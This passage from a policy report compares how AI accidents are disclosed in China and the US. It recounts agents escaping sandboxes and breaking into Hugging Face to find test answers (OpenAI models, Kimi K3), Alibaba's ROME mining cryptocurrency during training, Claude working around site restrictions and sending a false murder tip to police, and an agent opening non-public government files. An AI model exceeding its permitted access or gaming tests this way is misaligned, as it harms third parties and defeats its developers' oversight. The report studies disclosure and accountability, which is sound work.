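The accident is hard to date because the researchers don't say when the alerts came. Their paper appeared in December 2025, but they could have added the passage in a later revision. The passage drew wide notice only on 6 March 2026, when Alexander Long quoted it on X in a post that quickly drew over 1.1 million views, according to *Alibaba's AI Model Spontaneously Started Cryptomining and Hacking During Training*. By July, a news story on the OpenAI break-in, *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), had dated the discovery itself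 to March. Anyone relying on that story would probably conclude that Alibaba's team disclosed the accident almost at once, but nobody outside the team knows how long it waited.

If the violations had stopped after one morning, the researchers might have stuck with their first guess, blamed a hacker, and never checked the agent's logs. Even an honest company may therefore have recorded AI accidents as cyberattacks or faulty settings.

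MiniMax's announcement about M4 is harder to classify. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* ("China's MiniMax created an AI so dangerous that it attacked its own developers"), presents it as something close to a revolt. According to Ma, the company claimed only that M4 "demonstrated the ability" to attack MiniMax's infrastructure, which leaves open whether anyone had told it to.

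An unintended attack is somewhat more plausible because MiniMax made its findings partly in benchmark tests and partly in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many actions and learns from the ones that earn a reward. ROME's misbehaviour also arose in this kind of training. People choose the task in a benchmark test and usually study the result, but they can't follow every attempt in training on the scale MiniMax describes, with "million-scale sandboxes" and a design that keeps training going when single parts fail.

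MiniMax could settle the question by publishing what instructions M4 had, whether it reached real systems or copies, and when this happened. Until then, the case is a possible near miss. The company also had a commercial reason to publicize the case, because reports that a model is dangerously good at hacking make it look capable.

### What foreign researchers found

In January 2025, just after DeepSeek became famous, researchers at the American security firm Wiz examined its systems and found a database that anyone on the internet could open and take full control of. It contained more than a million lines of log entries, including secret keys and users' conversations with the chatbot. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

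*DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the public learned of the exposed database on 29 January. According to Tech Monitor, the log entries went back to 6 January. If the database was new on that date, at most 23 days passed between the start of the leak and the announcement. Wiz stayed silent for part of that time because it was waiting for a fix, which is usual practice.

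DeepSeek's duty to its users is less clear. The company could argue that closing the database prevented harm, which would free it from the legal duty to notify them. If it knew that someone had copied the chats and told nobody, that would be concealment, but Wiz's discovery doesn't show that anyone else accessed the database.

Foreign researchers can find such faults only in systems they can reach, namely released models and servers connected to the internet. Their findings do reach China. After the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a test, a Chinese news site published Phoenix's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) ("Kimi K3 loses control too: top-student AI escapes the sandbox just to find answers"). The article also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute rejected part of the firm's account of the test environment. So Chinese media can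 discuss a leading domestic model's misbehaviour, at least when the test took place abroad and no harm followed.

### What families and reporters made public

The Xiaomi crash happened at about 10:44 p.m. on Saturday 29 March 2025, on an expressway in the eastern province of Anhui. According to the company's account, reported by Shen Xiaoge of the Chinese news site Jiemian, the car was driving itself at 116 km/h under the driver's supervision when it came to a stretch that roadworks had partly closed. The driver took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire, killing three university students.

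The Chinese news site The Paper reported the deaths, and by Tuesday Weibo users were discussing them widely. That day Xiaomi published its account and its shares fell by as much as 5%, according to Global Times. The city of Tongling set up an investigation team. Xiaomi said it had given police the car's driving and system data, according to Caixin Global's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025).

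Arguments about the facts began within days. The car news site Carscoops, citing the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, reported that one victim's father said police had told him the car key failed to unlock the doors after the impact. Xiaomi said it could not yet confirm whether the doors could be opened, according to Carscoops. The company also denied online claims that the car had caught fire spontaneously and blamed the fire on damage from the collision (Yicai Global, *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire*).

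Disputing accusations in public is not suppressing them. But Xiaomi had an advantage in the argument because the speeds and the moment when the driver took over came from its own records. Police could check those records, while the families and reporters had to rely on what the company or the police told them.

Stricter rules for driver assistance followed the crash, though some were already under way. Caixin Global's *In China's EV Race, Safety Can't Be Shoved to the Back Seat* (2025) dates a government notice on vehicle approvals, recalls and software updates to February 2025, a month before the crash. The industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems on 17 September. That year, one carmaker recalled many vehicles because of defects in such a system. An official of the market regulator urged companies to stop "sacrificing safety for speed to market",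 much the same words Kelley had used about Beijing.

Cars are also subject to a reporting duty that has no clear equivalent for chatbots and agents. Since March 2019, the market regulator has required that relevant accidents involving electric and other new-energy vehicles be investigated immediately and the results reported to it. It can then open an inquiry into defects and warn consumers. An engineer at Xiaomi who learns of a fatal crash therefore has a fairly clear idea of who must be told, while ROME's developers had to work out what kind of event they were dealing with.

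### What happened in the street, and what regulators announced

The robotaxi failure in Wuhan happened on public roads, so it was public without anyone having to disclose it. The reported freeze on new licences suggests that national regulators soon knew of it too. Bystanders can film the cars, but they would need the operator's logs to determine the cause. Faulty driving software, a lost network connection or a mistake in a control room could each disable many vehicles at once, but only the software fault would clearly be an AI accident.

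Near misses on the road are easier to overlook. If a robotaxi runs a red light at an empty junction, its passenger may be the only person there and may not notice. Even in a city where many people carry phones, bystanders will mainly record failures that block traffic or hurt someone.

Regulators were the first to speak publicly about OpenClaw, an AI agent created by an Austrian programmer. In March, the national cyber emergency team warned of accidental deletions and said that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (the agent's emblem is a lobster), which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. AI Safety in China reports that the phrase passed 1 million views on the social network RedNote, and that people forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency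 team's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat.

So the Chinese authorities can warn a very large audience about an AI danger within weeks. But this was an easy case for them, because the program was a foreigner's and the warning embarrassed no Chinese developer. They also didn't have to admit any failure of supervision, since they were only warning about what an agent might do.

No regulator was the first to announce a specific accident at a Chinese AI company in any of the six cases. We would expect this, because the rules require companies to report serious incidents to officials within hours but don't require anyone to publish the reports. We can't tell from this whether officials had received any reports.

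### Whether any case shows concealment

None of these cases documents a company or official knowingly hiding an AI accident from someone entitled to know about it. This offers limited reassurance, because the list, like the one for other industries, leaves out any cover-up that succeeded.

Failed cover-ups are more informative, since they come to light. Suppose companies had tried to hide six accidents that outsiders witnessed, and each attempt had a one-in-three chance of failing. The chance that all six stayed hidden would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, so a thorough search that found no failed cover-up would be decent evidence against six such attempts. For accidents inside a laboratory, the chance of exposure might be only 2% each. The chance that all six stayed hidden would then be 0.98⁶, or about 89%, and finding nothing would be very weak evidence.

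A thorough search would have to cover deleted Chinese articles, because the cases described here come from reports that stayed available. China Digital Times, a site based in California, archives deleted articles and leaked instructions to the Chinese press. A researcher could search such archives for AI company names together with words like 失控 ("loss of control"), 事故 ("accident") and 泄露 ("leak"), then check which articles are missing from the original sites.

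A missing article would not prove that anyone hid an accident. The author may have withdrawn it because it was wrong, or a platform may have removed it over an unrelated sentence. To show concealment, a researcher would need independent confirmation of the accident and evidence that the person who hid it knew what had happened. It would also matter who had already been told. If a company had informed the regulator and its customers before censors removed a news story, the company would not have concealed the accident, even though the censors kept it from the public.

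### How incident databases miss Chinese accidents

Two public collections contain more cases. The AI Incident Database depends mainly on people submitting links to published reports of harm or near harm. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event under one number. The OECD's monitor uses software to process news articles. It separates incidents, in which an AI system has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which harm is plausible but has not happened. Its summaries and the reasons for each classification are labeled "AI generated".

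Counting entries in such a monitor can overstate the number of accidents. The Xiaomi crash, for example, appears at least twice. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 AI-Driven Crash in China* (2025) dates from three days after the crash, when the investigation had barely begun, and attributes the deaths to a malfunction of the driver-assistance system. The later OECD entry adds that the driver had taken control seconds before the impact. Someone counting entries could record these as two crashes with different explanations. They might also count the OECD entry about carmakers that use AI to shorten development, which describes no accident.

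Both collections rely on published reports, so they can't include an accident that a company has kept secret. They can also miss published accidents, because much Chinese discussion takes place inside apps such as WeChat, where foreign volunteers and news-gathering software may not find it, and an article may disappear before anyone submits it. The ROME accident was public for some time before news outlets reported it, because the account was in the middle of a long technical paper.

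The wording of a report also affects whether a monitor catches it. The software's explanations for the Xiaomi and car-development entries both rest on the fact that an article "explicitly mentions" AI. A monitor that looks for AI could miss a local newspaper story that blames a traffic jam on a "system fault" without saying that the vehicles were driving themselves. It could also have missed the Alibaba case if the team had published its first impression, that the mining was a break-in by hackers.

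### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Suppose, using invented figures, that database A contains 40 Chinese AI incidents and database B contains 30, with 12 in both. Together they contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents.

Database A has caught 12 of the 30 incidents in B, or 40%. If it has also caught 40% of all incidents, then its 40 entries are 40% of the total, and the total is 100. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

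40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The databases would then have recorded 58 incidents and missed 42. Even under ideal conditions, an overlap as small as 12 makes the estimated total imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 incidents.

Clerical mistakes can also change the estimate. If three of B's 30 entries are duplicates, like the second entry for the Xiaomi crash, B contains only 27 incidents and the estimate falls to 40 × 27 / 12 = 90. If researchers overlook three of the 12 matches, perhaps because an event appears as a car crash in one database and a battery fire in the other, the estimate rises to 40 × 30 / 9, or about 133.

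A bigger difficulty is that some accidents are much easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 50 conspicuous and 50 obscure, and two databases each independently catch 70% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each database will contain 35 + 5 = 40 incidents. On average they will share 24.5 conspicuous incidents and 0.5 obscure ones, or 25 in all. The formula then gives 40 × 40 / 25 = 64, which is more than a third too low. A larger overlap lowers the estimate, and these databases overlap heavily because both mostly caught the conspicuous incidents.

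The method cannot count accidents that never leave a laboratory. In the example of two lists of 40 and 30 accidents with 12 in common, developers might also have had 200 accidents inside their own test environments that nobody outside heard of. Neither database could have caught these, so the lists and their overlap would be the same. The estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 300, and it would not change even if there were 2,000 hidden accidents.

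To estimate laboratory accidents in this way, researchers would need two lists on which such accidents could appear. These might be the reports that companies send to the CAC and an anonymous survey of engineers. Someone would have to match accidents across the lists without exposing the engineers. The estimate would still be too low if engineers were most willing to mention the same accidents that companies report.

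### Military AI

Accidents involving military AI are the hardest to discover, because almost none of the people who exposed the civilian cases have access to it. Foreign researchers can't download a weapon's software, and there are no customers to complain. State-secrecy rules keep incident reports out of the ordinary channels. A large accident might leave physical traces, as the apparent submarine accident at Wuhan did, but a satellite picture of a wrecked drone would not show whether its software, engine or operator was at fault.

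Chinese military writers discuss unreliable AI in public. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown University centre, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. He found defence experts who worried about shortages of good data, weak sensors and networks, and whether AI would be trustworthy enough for war. The articles are evidence that some people in the Chinese military think about failure, but they aren't accident reports. An author may also stress a weakness to win research funding, or may be repeating a problem from American publications.

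Details that a general essay wouldn't need, such as the name of an exercise or the number of failed trials, would suggest that an article in this literature draws on a real accident. A sudden new rule for the operators of one particular system would also suggest one. An article that only warns that image recognition can mistake one object for another is little evidence that a Chinese weapon has done so.

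Procurement records are more concrete. Chinese military units and state-owned arms makers publish some of their tenders and contracts, and CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. Such records show what the military wants to buy, which an accident might change. If a unit bought 20 autonomous boats in March, then ordered six more and an urgent upgrade to their collision-avoidance software in September, that would be a good reason to examine satellite pictures of its harbour from the months between. But the unit may have been enlarging its fleet, or have planned the upgrade from the start. The most sensitive purchases are also unlikely to appear in public records.

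In the sense used here, a supplier or officer conceals a failure by hiding it from the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, not by keeping it secret from foreigners. An official who has taken a supplier's money has a strong reason not to report that its product failed. In 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the military's equipment department, for bribery. Because of such corruption, China's leaders may be poorly informed about some military accidents.

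In peacetime, silence about military accidents is therefore almost worthless as evidence. War would remove some of the secrecy. If China struck a school after mistaking it for a bunker, the kind of error Drexel imagined, the other side would have a strong reason to publicise it. Investigators could count the dead and identify the missile from its fragments. They would still have trouble showing whether a person or a program had chosen the target, and only the Chinese military would have the records needed to find out.

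## Applying the same tests to American developers

Drexel and Kelley called the danger of AI accidents "most severe in China". That is a comparison, so evidence against Chinese companies supports it only where American companies do better. The same checks apply to the United States: what developers and officials give up for safety, what they publish, how their accidents came to light and what the law requires them to report.

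### Choices between speed and delay

American developers have weakened their promises to halt development. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to stop if it couldn't control its models' risks, according to Euronews' *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026). The company argued that pausing on its own would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry. American critics attribute much the same reasoning to Beijing. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety".

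Yet the same companies did hold things back in 2026:

- On 7 April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations.
- OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily stopped some training and cybersecurity tests.
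- On 28 September OpenAI abandoned a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it frequently ignored instructions.
- On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect it better from theft and improve its alignment (how well it follows human values).

Some of these decisions were smaller commercial sacrifices than they seem. A model that ignores instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI had a business reason to drop it. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, dismissed the Mythos announcement as part of Anthropic's "history of scare tactics", and a company can gain customers by describing its product as dangerously capable.

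The postponed training run is harder to dismiss. Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. If Anthropic's own lead is about that long, a six-week delay could use up 15% to 23% of it. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given up as much, though Z.ai (Zhipu) held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and MiniMax kept some of M4's capabilities out of the public version. A delay may also do more harm to a company that is behind.

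The US government has sent mixed signals about restricting AI developers. On 12 June, according to Euronews, the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models, and kept the restriction in place for 18 days. Anthropic said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In July, however, Trump said he didn't want restrictions on American companies to mean that "all of a sudden we come in second to China".

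That order did sacrifice speed, but it addressed misuse of the models by foreign nationals, which falls under the security sense of *anquan*. Neither government is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model because it might cause an accident.

### Grades and promises to report

In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, in which Zhipu and Alibaba received a D- and DeepSeek an F, the American companies did better on average:

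| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

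The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.

The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The gap between Anthropic (2.66) and xAI (0.65) is almost twice the gap between those averages, so the company matters more than the country. On current harms, Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than both Meta and xAI. The leading American companies also have gaps in their testing. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use, during which an unreleased model can cause an accident.

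The companies' promises to report serious incidents vary even more:

- Anthropic has a written procedure with a named role, the AI Incident Commander, and undertakes to report to the authorities by the legal deadlines.
- OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.
- Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't reduced.
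- Meta would give the authorities summaries of its risk assessments "as appropriate", and would update its published safety report on a model after a major incident.
- The institute found no promise from xAI.

These entries predate the July accidents. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found no incident-reporting framework at Anthropic either. California's reporting law took effect between the two editions, and Anthropic's procedure refers to it, so the law probably prompted at least part of the improvement.

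In the same edition, Zhipu said it had a documented emergency plan, a named incident commander and round-the-clock contacts with the relevant government agencies. The institute couldn't verify this, but on paper Zhipu was better prepared than OpenAI to tell its government about an accident.

These grades can't fairly be compared with SemiAnalysis's finding that Chinese companies published safety results for 3.6% of their releases. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, and including small variants can distort the comparison. Suppose an American company releases four flagships, all with safety results, and a Chinese company releases four flagships, two of them with results, along with 40 variants that have none. Their disclosure rates are 100% and 4.5%. Counting only flagships narrows the gap to 100% and 50%. A fair comparison would cover the same dates and kinds of model for both countries,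 and use the same rule for matching a result to a release.

Even Anthropic, the company with the best grade, withholds a good deal. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The evidence concerned the pace of research rather than accidents, but METR could examine it and the public couldn't. China's CAICT treats the names of the models it rates as high-risk in roughly the same way.

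### Five American accidents and who revealed them

Five American cases from 2026 have reasonably clear dates:

| What happened | When | Who told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 1 week, then 12 days |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI told his government | 14 weeks |
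| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
| Claude entered a fourth organisation's system | January | Anthropic | More than 6 months |
| Claude sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | The police, after Anthropic told them | 12 weeks |

In the first case, OpenAI's models were taking an internal test of hacking skill when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its models were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned this only after Hugging Face's announcement, when employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18–19 July.

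Hugging Face revealed the break-in, and OpenAI quickly disclosed that its models were responsible once it knew. OpenAI also disclosed that the models had used accounts on four other services, brought in outside reviewers, and later published a full technical report. But because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have said anything otherwise.

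The Australian case reflects less well on OpenAI. The company told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI may have known for most of that time and kept the accident from the government, which had the best claim to be told, or it may have found out only in September, which would mean it had a monitoring problem.

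Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its own models, but it began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, then complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth incident, and according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic came across the records in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic later released a transcript of one incident so that others could check its analysis.

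On 9 October Anthropic published a further report on unintended actions by Claude involving real websites, including some run by federal, state and local government. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) notes that Anthropic left out the organisations' names because some of them asked it to. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

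The false tip to Philadelphia police was one of these actions. According to Fortune, the police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. The police spoke publicly before the company's report came out, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, though Anthropic notified them 81 days after it was sent.

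Anthropic deserves criticism for the delay, but without its own review, probably nobody would have connected the tip with an AI. Alibaba likewise disclosed something outsiders had no realistic way of discovering when it reported that its agent ROME had mined cryptocurrency during training.

### What California and New York require

Two American states have passed laws on reporting AI accidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

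| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| If someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who must hear of it | The state, or in urgent cases an authority such as the police | The same |
| What developers must publish | Their safety frameworks | Their safety frameworks |

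Like China's cybersecurity rules, both laws require developers to report incidents to the state but not to publish the reports. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year, which should at least give outsiders a count of reported incidents. The public frameworks also help a little, because readers can compare a company's promises with its later conduct.

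China's deadline for most developers is much shorter, at four hours. But the American laws cover something that the Chinese thresholds don't mention. Both states define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
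4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The fourth event can be a near miss, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. If a Chinese developer's model did the same thing, the developer would have to decide whether a vague catch-all applied.

The American definition would miss most of the accidents in the table. The false tip injured nobody and had nothing to do with catastrophe. The break-ins are not known to have killed or hurt anyone, so a developer would have to report them only if its models had used deception against the developer and the danger was great enough. Whether the Hugging Face case meets those conditions could be argued either way. The public may have to rely on the developer to disclose such accidents voluntarily, as it may when a Chinese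 agent reaches a stranger's server.

The penalties are also similar. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and China can fine an organisation up to about $1.4 million. Both sums are small for a large AI company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, so the law isn't evidence that the industry wanted to be open.

### More openness or worse practice

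The public record of 2026 contains more accidents inside American laboratories than inside Chinese ones. This could mean that American developers are more dangerous, that their models are more capable, that they run more tests, or that they admit more of their accidents.

The models' capability explains the Hugging Face case quite well. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models from the internet, and a weaker model would probably have stayed inside. Capability doesn't explain Anthropic's break-ins, which happened because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the models with internet access. Checking the connection is a basic precaution, and Anthropic missed the problem for months.

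If Chinese developers haven't reported an accident like the false tip, their distance from the frontier is an even poorer explanation. The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and any modern agent can easily fill in a web form. Chinese developers have had models that could do this for some time. They may not run such tests on live websites, may not have noticed an accident, or may not have told anyone.

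The number of tests a developer runs can greatly affect how many incidents it has to report. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in every 47,000. A Chinese developer that made the same mistakes but ran a tenth as many tests should expect 0.3 incidents. If incidents happen independently, the chance of having none is e^(−0.3), or about 74%, so even a completely honest developer would most likely have nothing to report.

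Openness probably explains more of the difference than capability does. In four of the five American cases, the public learned what had happened because the developer told someone. If American accidents were five times as likely as Chinese ones to become public, five known American cases for every known Chinese case would mean that both countries had the same number of accidents.

But this openness is recent. By 1 July 2026, Claude had broken into at least two organisations and an OpenAI agent had opened the Australian files, but the public knew about none of it. The disclosures came only after Hugging Face, an outsider, caught one of the agents. Chinese developers have not yet had a comparable shock, so their present silence may be more like American silence in June than a cover-up.

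### Differences that survive a like-for-like comparison

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more about safety than the leading Chinese developers do, and a fairer count would probably still show this difference. xAI is no better than the Chinese companies. The two countries' reporting laws have different deadlines and definitions, but neither country gives the public a right to read accident reports.

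The larger difference is who else can speak. Philadelphia's police and Australia's prime minister criticised American developers by name, and Reuters published details that OpenAI had not announced about its discovery. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. Chinese journalists did report the Xiaomi crash and Kimi K3's escape from a foreign test. But a developer that needs permission to talk to reporters can't easily disclose an accident, even if it wants to.

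Developers and families can also turn to the American courts. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude, the company sued, and a federal judge put a related White House directive on hold. A Chinese developer would find it much harder to defy its government in this way. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and American lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents. Chinese courts also hear claims over AI harm, but claimants there have much weaker powers to obtain an opponent's records. Lawsuits over harm help only when a victim or their family knows that an AI system was involved.

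Whistleblowers matter most for accidents inside a laboratory, and the United States protects them better than China does, though less than one might hope. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, while China's incident hotline comes with no protection from dismissal. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't match their policies, and criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An engineer in either country who reveals a hidden near miss may lose a job and face a lawsuit, but a Chinese engineer has less legal protection and fewer reporters free to publish the story.

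## What governments would have to share to check each other's accident reports

American and Chinese laws require developers to report some AI accidents to their own authorities, but don't give the other country's government a right to hear about them. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou, the Chinese government could keep the news from the US government without concealing anything in the sense used here. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel, which the two governments can use to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government has published a duty to give such warnings.

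### The September agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Bessent had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry counted these talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations.

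Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ slightly:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

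"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two sides probably mean the same thing. But most people in the field use the term for AI far more capable than any human, so in a dispute an American official could argue that a false tip from a small model was not an "SI incident". More importantly, in both versions the governments promised to set up a channel but not to use it.

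The leaders seem to have agreed before their officials had worked out the details. A week after the summit, the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the proposal as a future step.

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list such topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

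It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned neither the dialogue nor the channel. Five days later, a photo caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due in November. As far as is publicly known, neither government has confirmed a session since then or sent a warning through the channel. Warnings would probably be confidential, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that none have been exchanged.

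### Who would call, who would answer, and about what

EconoTimes found no public statement of which incidents qualify for a warning, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

Staffing would be hard because the officials who lead AI talks are generally not the ones who receive accident reports. When the two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the CAC, which now receives Chinese companies' incident reports, took part only as a supporting agency. More recently, the trade negotiators have coordinated AI issues, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University in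 Shanghai. They have the advantage of meeting often, but they are not the people a developer would call in an emergency. In California, accident reports go to a state office, and someone would have to pass them to the federal government before Bessent's department could tell Beijing.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

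On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister. The line worked, but Beijing declined the call and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. At the September 2026 summit the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), but a memorandum can't force a minister to take a call.

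The balloon also shows why a call that does go through may not settle what happened. Beijing had already told Washington that wind had accidentally blown a civilian weather craft off course. Washington did not believe it, and the debris supported the American view that the balloon carried surveillance equipment. Yet American officials later considered it possible that wind had carried it off its intended route, and the Pentagon concluded that it had not collected intelligence over the United States. The Chinese message may therefore have been false about the balloon's purpose but true about the accident, and a phone call could not have established that.

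An AI accident could easily cause the same confusion. Suppose an agent being tested in California gets into a Chinese port's computers. The port's engineers see an intrusion from the United States, and an American official calls to say it was unintended. Christopher LaRoche, whose Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article is cited by EconoTimes, warned that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A government caught spying could also claim that its operation was an AI accident, and without a way to check, the other side couldn't tell that claim from an honest report.

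### What radiation does for the nuclear convention

On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes soon worked out that the radiation hadn't come from their plant, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. By September governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both China and the United States later ratified. It requires a country to notify affected states at once if an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety there. The country must then supply details such as the location, the likely cause and the weather.

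The convention has no inspectors. It works mainly because a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to measure it, often before the government has decided what to say.

Even so, a government may deny an accident that other countries have detected. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied an accident there. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to be dangerous, so Russia may not have had a duty to notify anyone. But outsiders knew that something had happened and roughly where, although the operator never admitted it.

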